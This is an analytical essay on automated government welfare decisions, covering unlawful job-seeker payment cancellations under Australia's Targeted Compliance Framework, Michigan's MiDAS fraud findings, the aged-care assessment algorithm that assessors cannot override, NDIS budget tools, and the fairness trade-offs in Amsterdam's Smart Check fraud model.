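Australian job seekers usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do other tasks in return for their benefit. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalty rules administered through a largely automated system, has governed what happens when they don't.

A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether she is capable of meeting the framework's requirements, she can enter the "penalty zone". Her first failure there costs her one week's payment, and her second costs two weeks' payment. The third leads to cancellation, so she loses four weeks' payment and has to reapply. Four weeks' payment is about A$1,430 for someone on A$715.10 a fortnight, the lowest job-seeker rate in 2025.

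Unlike Robodebt, this process involved a human decision just before cancellation. An officer at Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If not satisfied that there was one, the officer recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment.

Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment once there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The officer now also had to judge whether cancellation was an appropriate response to what the person had done. The government's notes on the Bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

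Nobody changed the software or the officers' procedures to match the change in the law. Recording the failure still triggered the cancellation, and the officers did not consider the question that the law now required them to consider. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful from April 2022 until they stopped in July 2024.

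The cancellations affected 964 people. Some readers of the Ombudsman's report may misread the number as 9,642, because the marker for footnote 2 directly follows it. The report's own timeline has 964, as does AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

An officer using the discretion properly might still have cancelled some of the 964 payments. By August 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework, was reviewing each case and arranging compensation.

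### Three years of missed chances

The mistake began while officials were still drafting the Bill, a year before it took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" |
| 27 April 2021 | The agencies meet, and DEWR repeats that it expects no change to processes |
| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raise the problem |
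| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | DEWR receives the final advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR tells the Ombudsman |

Services Australia asked the right question in April 2021 and described a meeting about it as "critically important". But it raised no further concerns after DEWR assured it that the Bill would only support existing practice. It had no record of how it had satisfied itself on this point.

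Within DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked. The lawyers, who never intended the new wording to support automated decisions, thought the policy team understood what it meant. The teams would probably have found the problem in one meeting if somebody had described, step by step, what happened after an officer recorded a failure.

The agencies' later checks were unlikely to catch the legal error. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia checked whether a sample of decisions had legal support, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellation was lawful.

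The same Act also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility for job seekers using digital services. More than three years later, the framework was still a draft. The secretary had delayed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automation.

After the outside lawyers spotted the error, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September 2023, when there was only a risk that they were unlawful, but thought it plainly knew enough to do so by March 2024. His caution about the earlier date seems generous to DEWR. Letting all 964 people keep four weeks' payment would have cost roughly A$1.4 million to A$1.6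 million at 2025 rates, leaving aside any effect on how many people met their obligations. Pausing for part of that period would have cost less, and DEWR could have resumed if the advice had supported the cancellations.

Despite the pause, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the Act. DEWR did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September 2024.

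DEWR then hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the whole system. In June 2025 Deloitte reported that the computer system was increasingly unstable and that Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions. Deloitte later had to correct some footnotes and references in its report, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. The Ombudsman's conclusion about the cancellations does not depend on Deloitte's work, because he conducted his own investigation. He published a second report in December 2025, and DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

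### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS that treated mismatched records as proof of fraud. A conflict between a claimant's information and an employer's could trigger an accusation. MiDAS could also spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, which made people appear to have worked while they were unemployed. Suspicion could become a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer a questionnaire. The state later acknowledged that no one had double-checked the program's conclusions and that it had added large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

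People often quote a 93% error rate for MiDAS. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives it as the rate for the system, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that it applies to findings that no human had reviewed. It is also a share of fraud accusations, not of all unemployment claims. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people and reversed 85%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), though that figure may also cover only the fully automated cases. By either figure, a claimant whom MiDAS accused without human review was far more likely to be innocent than guilty.

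The agency began refunding US$20.8 million in 2017. These repayments did not settle a class action alleging that the agency had seized wages and tax refunds without due process (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In October 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

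### When the specification is unlawful

A specification sets out what a program is supposed to do. Arkansas's program did not follow its specification on cerebral palsy, but Robodebt's central calculation did follow its specification, dividing annual pay by 26 as the designers intended.

The Targeted Compliance Framework had both programming errors and rules that departed from the law. Two programming errors kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, and the repairs introduced a third, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. Another error put 88 people into the penalty zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. DEWR's staff found all of these errors themselves, sometimes after years, because the software was breaking the department's own rules, whereas the unlawful cancellations complied with them.

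A shadow run would have missed them as well, because officers were not using the new discretion and their decisions would have matched the computer's in every case. Somebody had to compare the rules with the Act itself, which requires a lawyer who can read the statute and a technologist who can explain exactly what the program does next. Tests that check code against law build on that comparison.

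The two kinds of fault also differ in whether officials have a reason to defend them. Nobody in Arkansas gained from miscoding cerebral palsy, so officials had little reason to defend the error once it was discovered. But Robodebt's projected savings depended on averaging, and officials would have had to give up those savings if they admitted that averaging was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments attach any legal advice on the need for legislation to their budget proposals, which would have put the 2014 warning before Cabinet. It also recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts. This would help with systems that are hard to understand, but Robodebt was not hard to understand. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals understood averaging well enough to reject it in numerous cases between 2015 and 2019.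 However, they could cancel only the debt under appeal, and Human Services kept sending out the rest.

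## Australian aged care and disability funding: results that staff cannot change

In the job-seeker cancellations, the software did not apply a discretion that Parliament had given officers. Aged care assessors, by contrast, have lost their discretion to adjust the computer's result. Since 1 November 2025, they have had no power to change the level of home support it assigns, even when they think the level is plainly wrong.

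That level determines how much funding an older person gets from Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for help such as cleaning and meals so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It has eight levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

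### From the interview to the funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The questions cover illnesses and medicines, walking, washing, eating, handling money, memory, mood, loneliness, the safety of the home and the help a carer already gives. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) is more than 400 pages long.

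Some answers lead to further questions. A woman who reports bladder trouble, for example, may be assessed with the Revised Urinary Incontinence Scale if she consents. The scale is one of 11 validated tools in the IAT, which are short tests that researchers have checked separately to see whether they measure what they should. Others cover mobility, depression and memory, and some are cognitive tests designed for Indigenous Australians. Only clinical assessors can use some of the tools, so a non-clinical assessor who reaches one of these has to involve a clinical colleague.

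This branching makes the first question on each subject very important. If a man with bladder trouble denies it out of embarrassment, the incontinence scale may never open, leaving the later calculation without a score.

Two algorithms then process the answers. One assigns the funding level, and the other assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is not artificial intelligence, because it follows rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. That description is fair, so anyone with the full rules should be able to work out a person's level by hand, but the public did not have those rules for most of the system's first year.

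The assessor still makes some of the decisions.

| Decision | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Answers and test scores | Assessor |
| Funding level for ongoing home support | Classification algorithm |
| Priority in the queue | Priority algorithm |
| Support plan | Assessor, within the limits of the computer's result |
| Short-term restorative care, end-of-life care, care after hospital, or a nursing-home place | Staff may override the computer's result |

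According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, on 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and more than 106,000 were waiting for the level of help approved for them. It also cites data showing that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding. Many were probably frail enough to have died anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the harm done by waiting. But someone with a year to live who is given a low priority category may get no help.

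According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), one family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. By the time her funding arrived, the questionnaire answers it was based on would have been almost a year old. In June 2026 the department added an indicator for progressive conditions to the questionnaire, but it can shorten a wait only if the priority algorithm takes it into account.

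### Where the rules came from

A royal commission on aged care recommended in 2021 that the government replace two separate assessment schemes with one. The department trialled the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. To turn answers into funding levels, it relied on experts who read people's answers and scored how much support each person would need.

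Hindustan Times calls this a second-best method. The better method is to assess a large number of people, record the care they then receive, and check whether that care produced good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this for the IAT.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the experts place a widow with early dementia at level 4, and all of them underestimate how often she will forget to eat. Rules built on their scores will place similar people at level 4 too. Comparing the rules with the experts would show perfect agreement. The error would appear only if someone followed the widow for the next year and found that she had lost ten kilos.

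Expert scores can still be a reasonable basis for the rules. A formula that draws on many experts' ratings can be better than any one expert, because it smooths out the differences between strict and lenient experts and the day-to-day variation in each expert's ratings. But it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

Each of the 11 tools has its own error rate, but random errors partly cancel when the tools are combined, so critics are only partly right that the errors compound. Suppose each tool gives a score from 0 to 10 and is typically wrong by one point, in a random direction. If the algorithm simply added the scores, the total would range from 0 to 110 and typically be wrong by about 3.3 points (the square root of 11). That is 3% of the range, compared with 10% for a single tool.

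Errors in the same direction add up. A proud man who understates every difficulty by one point ends up with a total 11 points too low. Even a 3-point error is enough to move a person who is close to the boundary between two levels. The real rules may not add scores. In that case, the effect of an error depends on which answers the rules combine and how, and a technologist would have to test it by changing the answers and seeing whether the level changes.

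### What the reviewers of the trial data checked

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 trial data, and the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released the review under freedom of information law. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, whether the tests measured what they were meant to and gave stable results, and whether the people in the trial had unusually high or low needs. It did not review the model the department was building from the data.

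Assessors rarely used some of the tools. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial (at most about 660) completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each of the two incontinence scales. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Even so, 660 people spread over eight levels is little data for deciding how much a bad score on one scale should add to someone's funding. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

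Hindustan Times reports a concern that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive and complex needs and give systematically less than experts would. If the concern is correct, the gaps in the trial data could be one cause, but nobody has shown that they are. The department has since had far more data, and says that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm.

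Taylor Fry also wrote that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding, which is in effect a shadow run. The firm assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its opinion did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to do without that person, and the firm urged the department not to rely on the opinion without validating the data further. At the time, the department planned to use the results of more testing to help decide how much of the final decision to leave to a human.

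To some extent the department followed this advice. Assessors began using the IAT in July 2024, sixteen months before the new programme started, and guidance from May 2025 still told them that they could accept or adjust its results. If the department recorded those adjustments, it has unusually good evidence for testing its own system. It could count how often assessors changed a result, whether they changed it to give more or less support, and which illnesses the disputed cases had in common. The comparison would be imperfect, because the algorithm and the law both changed before November 2025, but it would still have been a better guide to whether to remove the override than a trial that did not cover that question.

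### How assessors lost the override

Under the law, an assessor does the interview and a separate assessment delegate formally approves the services and the funding level. But the Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to set the level by the method in the rules, which is the algorithm. In an email of 14 October 2025, department officials said that delegates make these decisions "in practice" from the information in the IAT.

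The software still had override buttons, but on 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the department issued a revised assessment manual that limited their use. Staff could override the result to recommend short-term care, or a nursing-home place for someone not also recommended for ongoing home support. They were not to use an override to change a person's ongoing level, for instance from 3 to 4.

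Officials telephoned the assessment organisations about the change. Their talking points began with thanks for the assessors' expertise and a question about how staff were feeling, then covered the limits on overriding. Organisations whose assessors had been working under the May guidance had one day's notice of a large change in the job.

### The case for a fixed result

The department wants people with the same needs to get the same support, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Arkansas made much the same argument about its nurses. The argument is somewhat stronger in Australia because the assessors work for many different organisations, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, and generous assessors in one region could draw money away from another. The department also points out that funding is limited and that assessors still use clinical judgement when they choose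 the tools and record the answers.

Assessors do use judgement when they answer each question, but that is different from judging the result. For example, an assessor may correctly record that a man can walk, wash and cook. He also gets up at night to look for his dead wife, and has twice been found in the street. The assessor answers the questions about wandering correctly too. If the rules give him level 3, the assessor may be sure that he can't live safely at home on that amount, but she has nothing left to correct on the form.

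An assessor who can't openly correct a bad result might instead change the form, recording "needs some help" as "needs a lot of help". The department would then have neither consistent assessments nor an accurate record of how often its staff disagree with the algorithm. Letting assessors override results with written reasons would at least produce that record.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told journalists that she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Brant Fries, who designed Arkansas's method, had a similar complaint. Neither objected to using a formula. Henderson's anger suggests that the IAT is being used in a way that not all of its designers intended, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

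The average funding gap between neighbouring levels is about A$9,600 a year. If assessors used overrides to move 5% of people up one level and nobody down, the extra cost would be about A$48 million a year for every 100,000 people classified, compared with a government aged-care budget of A$44 billion. The cost could be higher, because an assessor visiting someone at home will find it much easier to add support than to take it away. But the department could monitor the rate of overrides and investigate organisations that used them unusually often.

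The queue is a harder problem than funding levels because, if the number of packages is fixed, an assessor who moves one person forward moves someone else back. A common rule is therefore more valuable for the queue, although it can still put the wrong people first.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

By early 2026 older people and their families were complaining publicly. In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). They wanted human oversight, transparency and a review process that older people could use. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the government started its own rapid review in June without announcing it. The article also described a man whom the system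 had placed in a low priority category before he died.

On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report with ten recommendations. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) covers his findings in detail.

His central legal point was that assessors have no authority to replace the computer's decision, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. He blamed the department, writing that it did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, "nor did it understand what legal framework it was meant to create", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. A similar misunderstanding lay behind the job-seeker cancellations.

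He also found that the public could not learn how the tool turned answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". A learned model can be hard to explain even for the people who built it, but the IAT runs on fixed rules. It was opaque to outsiders because the department had not published an adequate explanation.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the results became binding and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the information but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. The department could easily test this by giving a few independent analysts the answers from several hundred anonymised assessments, asking them to work out the levels from the published rules alone, and counting the mismatches.

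The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was that departments using automated decisions should give people a way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms. The second was to establish a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department is clearly responsible for the first failure. It seems less responsible for the second, since setting up an auditor for the whole of government is a task for ministers.

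The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of The Guardian's coverage, he found that the government's public information gave the impression that the trials and consultations had covered the current model, on which there had been no meaningful consultation. His objection was reasonable because a trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that people can answer them, but not that a later set of rules turns the answers into the right amount of money.

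Other findings were about people more than software. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications or enforced the quality controls in its contracts. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. These failures weaken the department's argument that the assessors' professional judgement is the safeguard, because the department can rely on that judgement only if it knows the assessors are qualified.

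The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. According to Orange City Life, Anderson said that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, which is a reasonable reading of the complaints he received. But complaints are not a sound basis for estimating the error rate, because people who are satisfied with their level don't write to an ombudsman. Anderson recommended an independent clinical evaluation. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish it in the first half of 2027.

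He also recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Reviews and escalation

People could already ask for a review of their level. Hindustan Times reports that about 800 had done so by the time the Ombudsman was investigating, and requests for information and help from the Older Persons Advocacy Network, a support organisation, rose by 50% in three months.

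At the 2024–25 rate, six months would produce about 100,000 assessments, so 800 requests would mean that fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. This low rate does not show that everyone else got the right level, because people often did not know why they had received their level, and the review process can be slow and stressful for someone who is ill enough to need home care. Clients in Arkansas had the same difficulty.

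In July 2026 the government announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer a result they think is wrong to the department. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. The route works only if the assessor recognises the error and takes the time to refer it, and the person who knows the client best still can't correct the result. On 16 October the government announced a further route for reviewing certain decisions. This appears to be the review for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027.

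How much this route helps will depend largely on what counts as exceptional. If only a rare disease or a sudden collapse qualifies, it will not help an 84-year-old woman with arthritis and failing memory whom the rules have placed one level too low, though her case may be more typical.

### Parliament's response

In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a private member's bill to let assessors change a result when their clinical judgement showed it to be inaccurate. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and would give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). That right matters most for people who have already lost out, because the override alone would help only those assessed after it began.

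The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that the Senate has passed a bill to restore human decisions and that the government is blocking it in the lower house, but a petition is a weak source for this. The government had not restored the override when a Senate committee issued its interim report on Support at Home.

That report makes 19 recommendations. The committee wants the law changed immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during the assessment. This goes further than either escalation route because the assessor could correct the result before it reached the client. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate people's needs, and criticism came from several parties. Penny Allman-Payne, the Greens senator who chairs the inquiry, accused the government of rationing care.

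The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, had given the committee a separate set of recommendations. Its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT alongside long waits, higher prices and the fees older people pay towards their care as things that too often speed up a person's decline. This usefully widens the focus beyond the algorithm, because even a perfectly accurate funding level does little for someone who waits ten months for the money or can't afford her share of the bill.

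The committee also wants the department to review the fees. People pay between 5% and 80% of the cost of services such as cleaning, gardening and preparing meals.

Responding to the Ombudsman's report, the health minister, Mark Butler, and the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the findings. After the committee reported, Rae mainly defended the government's funding. He said the government had doubled the aged-care budget since 2022 and that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of the lower house from the small Centre Alliance party, replied that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. She cited figures from Ageing Australia, an industry body, indicating that providers could have served another 30,000 people.

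If she is right, part of the queue exists for reasons that no priority algorithm can fix. The underspend comes to about A$13,000 for each of the 106,000 people waiting, more than a year of level 1 funding. It also weakens the argument that the budget can't cover a modest number of overrides.

### The National Disability Insurance Scheme

Most people over 65 who need care use the aged-care system. Younger Australians with a permanent and significant disability can apply to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which gives each participant a budget for support. Traditionally a planner considered what the person asked for, such as a wheelchair or 20 hours a week with a support worker, and decided whether each item was "reasonable and necessary". This was a matter of judgement, and two planners could easily reach different answers.

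The scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's needs, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Critics call this "robo-planning". The assessment is to use the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which Australian researchers developed. An assessor interviews participants about their health and daily life, and rates how often they need support and how much they need each time.

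Someone must then decide how much money those ratings justify, and either the ratings or that decision can be wrong. An interviewer might miss that a young man with autism needs a second worker on outings because he runs into traffic. Or the interviewer might record this need correctly, but the budget formula might give it too little weight. Research showing that I-CAN measures needs reliably would not show whether the formula weights them correctly. Arkansas, too, had much better evidence for its groups than for the hours it gave each of them.

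Aged care is a fairly direct warning for the NDIS. Aged care assessors at first had some freedom to adjust the tool's results, until a new rule removed it. Many of them learned about the rule only the day before it took effect. Disabled participants therefore have good reason to ask, before their budgets depend on a formula, whether an official may depart from the calculated amount and whether a tribunal may change it. A right to a fresh assessment would help them less than either of these powers, because a second interviewer who records the same answers will get the same budget.

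### General rules for automated decisions

Australia still deals with these systems one at a time, although the federal government has been preparing a general framework for automated decisions since the Robodebt Royal Commission. A duty to publish a system's rules before it took effect would have let outsiders examine the aged care classification algorithm in October 2025 instead of October 2026.

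A general duty of openness or fairness would not have given assessors their override back, because the Aged Care Act and its rules would still have required delegates to follow the algorithm. Assessors could change a level 3 to a level 4 only if the aged-care law itself were amended, as the Ombudsman, the Senate committee and Ruston have all proposed.

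## Amsterdam and Britain: models that choose which claimants to investigate

Unlike Australia's aged-care algorithm, a fraud-detection model only picks claims for officials to look at more closely. Amsterdam built one, Smart Check, tested it at length and then abandoned it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used one for several years and is now testing another.

### What Smart Check was for

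When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker read the application and passed it to the investigations department if it looked suspicious. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments might arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and the city gave them several versions of the model.

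Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted the model to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. They also knew that such a project could go badly wrong. The national government, which used an algorithm to profile parents, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare-benefit fraud. Most of the accused were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

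Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that calculates how much each input contributes to a score and adds up the results. An official can see, for example, that an earlier benefit claim raised an applicant's score and her savings lowered it. The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

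The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this training data. The city admitted that labelling an old case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so the model could have learned the prejudices of the people who labelled the cases. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

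Training on such a mixture makes the scores too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose 7% of ordinary applications deserved investigation, compared with half of the training cases. An application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation (odds of 56 to 44, multiplied by 7 to 93).

### Four ways to measure fairness

The city wanted Smart Check to work equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure that. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

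| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

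Amsterdam chose the second measure because a needless investigation hurts whoever goes through it, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It thought the fourth measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The choice was defensible, but if nine in ten applicants in a group had made errors, the model could wrongly flag every remaining applicant and still score only 10% on the second measure.

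The measures conflict because the groups had different base rates (the share of applications that were worth investigating). The figures above imply a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Those rates depend on investigators' judgements, so part of the gap may reflect prejudice.

A simpler example shows why different base rates cause problems. A model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups and catches 80% of the wrong claims in each. The false-flag rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong.

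| | Group A | Group B, same false-flag rate as A | Group B, same precision as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 95 | 20 |
| False-flag rate | 10% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% | 67% |

If the false-flag rates are equal, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be investigated, but 70% of the flags in group B are mistakes, compared with 33% in group A. If precision is equal instead, the share of mistaken flags is the same in both groups, but honest people in group A are almost five times as likely to be investigated as honest people in group B.

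In general, if p is the base rate, c the share of wrong claims that the model catches and f the false-flag rate, then precision is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). If c and f are the same for both groups, the group with the lower base rate must have the lower precision, unless the model never flags a correct claim. Otherwise, precision and f can both be equal across the groups only if c differs. Catching 17% of group A's wrong claims instead of 80% would achieve this, but few people would consider it an improvement.

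A bad model can improve on several measures of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But full equality on every measure is mathematically impossible, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, regarded this as a question for politics or ethics.

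### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city did a shadow run on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones the model flagged.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented these disparities, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

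The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few public bodies do. Unlike the model's mistakes, theirs fell more often on Dutch nationals and women.

To repair the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Suppose investigators had judged 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17 brings both totals to 52.5. The scientists would then adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, so that each group still adds up to 100. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts which cases were judged worth investigating, so a model trained on it is less likely to penalise inputs that correlate with nationality.

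The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before. The city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the repaired model might be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

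Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, that the model judged applications better than a staff member and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Both claims went beyond the evidence because the model had not yet screened applications as they came in.

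### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources differ on the exact months. The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that the model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, or 26%. For each flagged application, an employee worked through a six-question checklist and decided whether it needed investigating. Applicants could opt out of the model, but none did.

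The bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than caseworkers' had been.

Çapkurt, by contrast, cites a letter from the alderman in charge and writes that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The journalists' account has better support because they analysed counts of right and wrong flags from the pilot, although the city had to compile those counts itself for privacy reasons. Çapkurt and the journalists may also mean different things by "effective", since a model that flags far more people can find more errors in total even if no larger share of its flags is correct.

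The city could have fixed the excess of flags fairly easily by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. It may have arisen because the city had adjusted the model until the gap closed on old applications, and a somewhat different set of people applied in 2023.

Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot was small. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged only about 26 more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

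A second shadow run, using the repaired model on new applications, could have revealed much of this at less risk to applicants. It would also have let the city compare the model directly with its caseworkers. The city couldn't do this in the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening.

### The welfare clients' objections

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, had opposed the project well before the pilot. City staff presented their plan to it in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In response to its comments, they reduced the number of inputs and stopped using age as one. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and stopped taking part.

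The letter came two months before the first bias test, so a better result would not have answered it. The council thought it disproportionate to run every applicant through an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That complaint was reasonable, and the council's members knew what an investigation was like. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional about the benefit system ever to support the idea.

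In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents Smart Check as an example of involving residents and thanks the council for "valuable input", but doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* suggests that such distrust is hard to remove. In the study, even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

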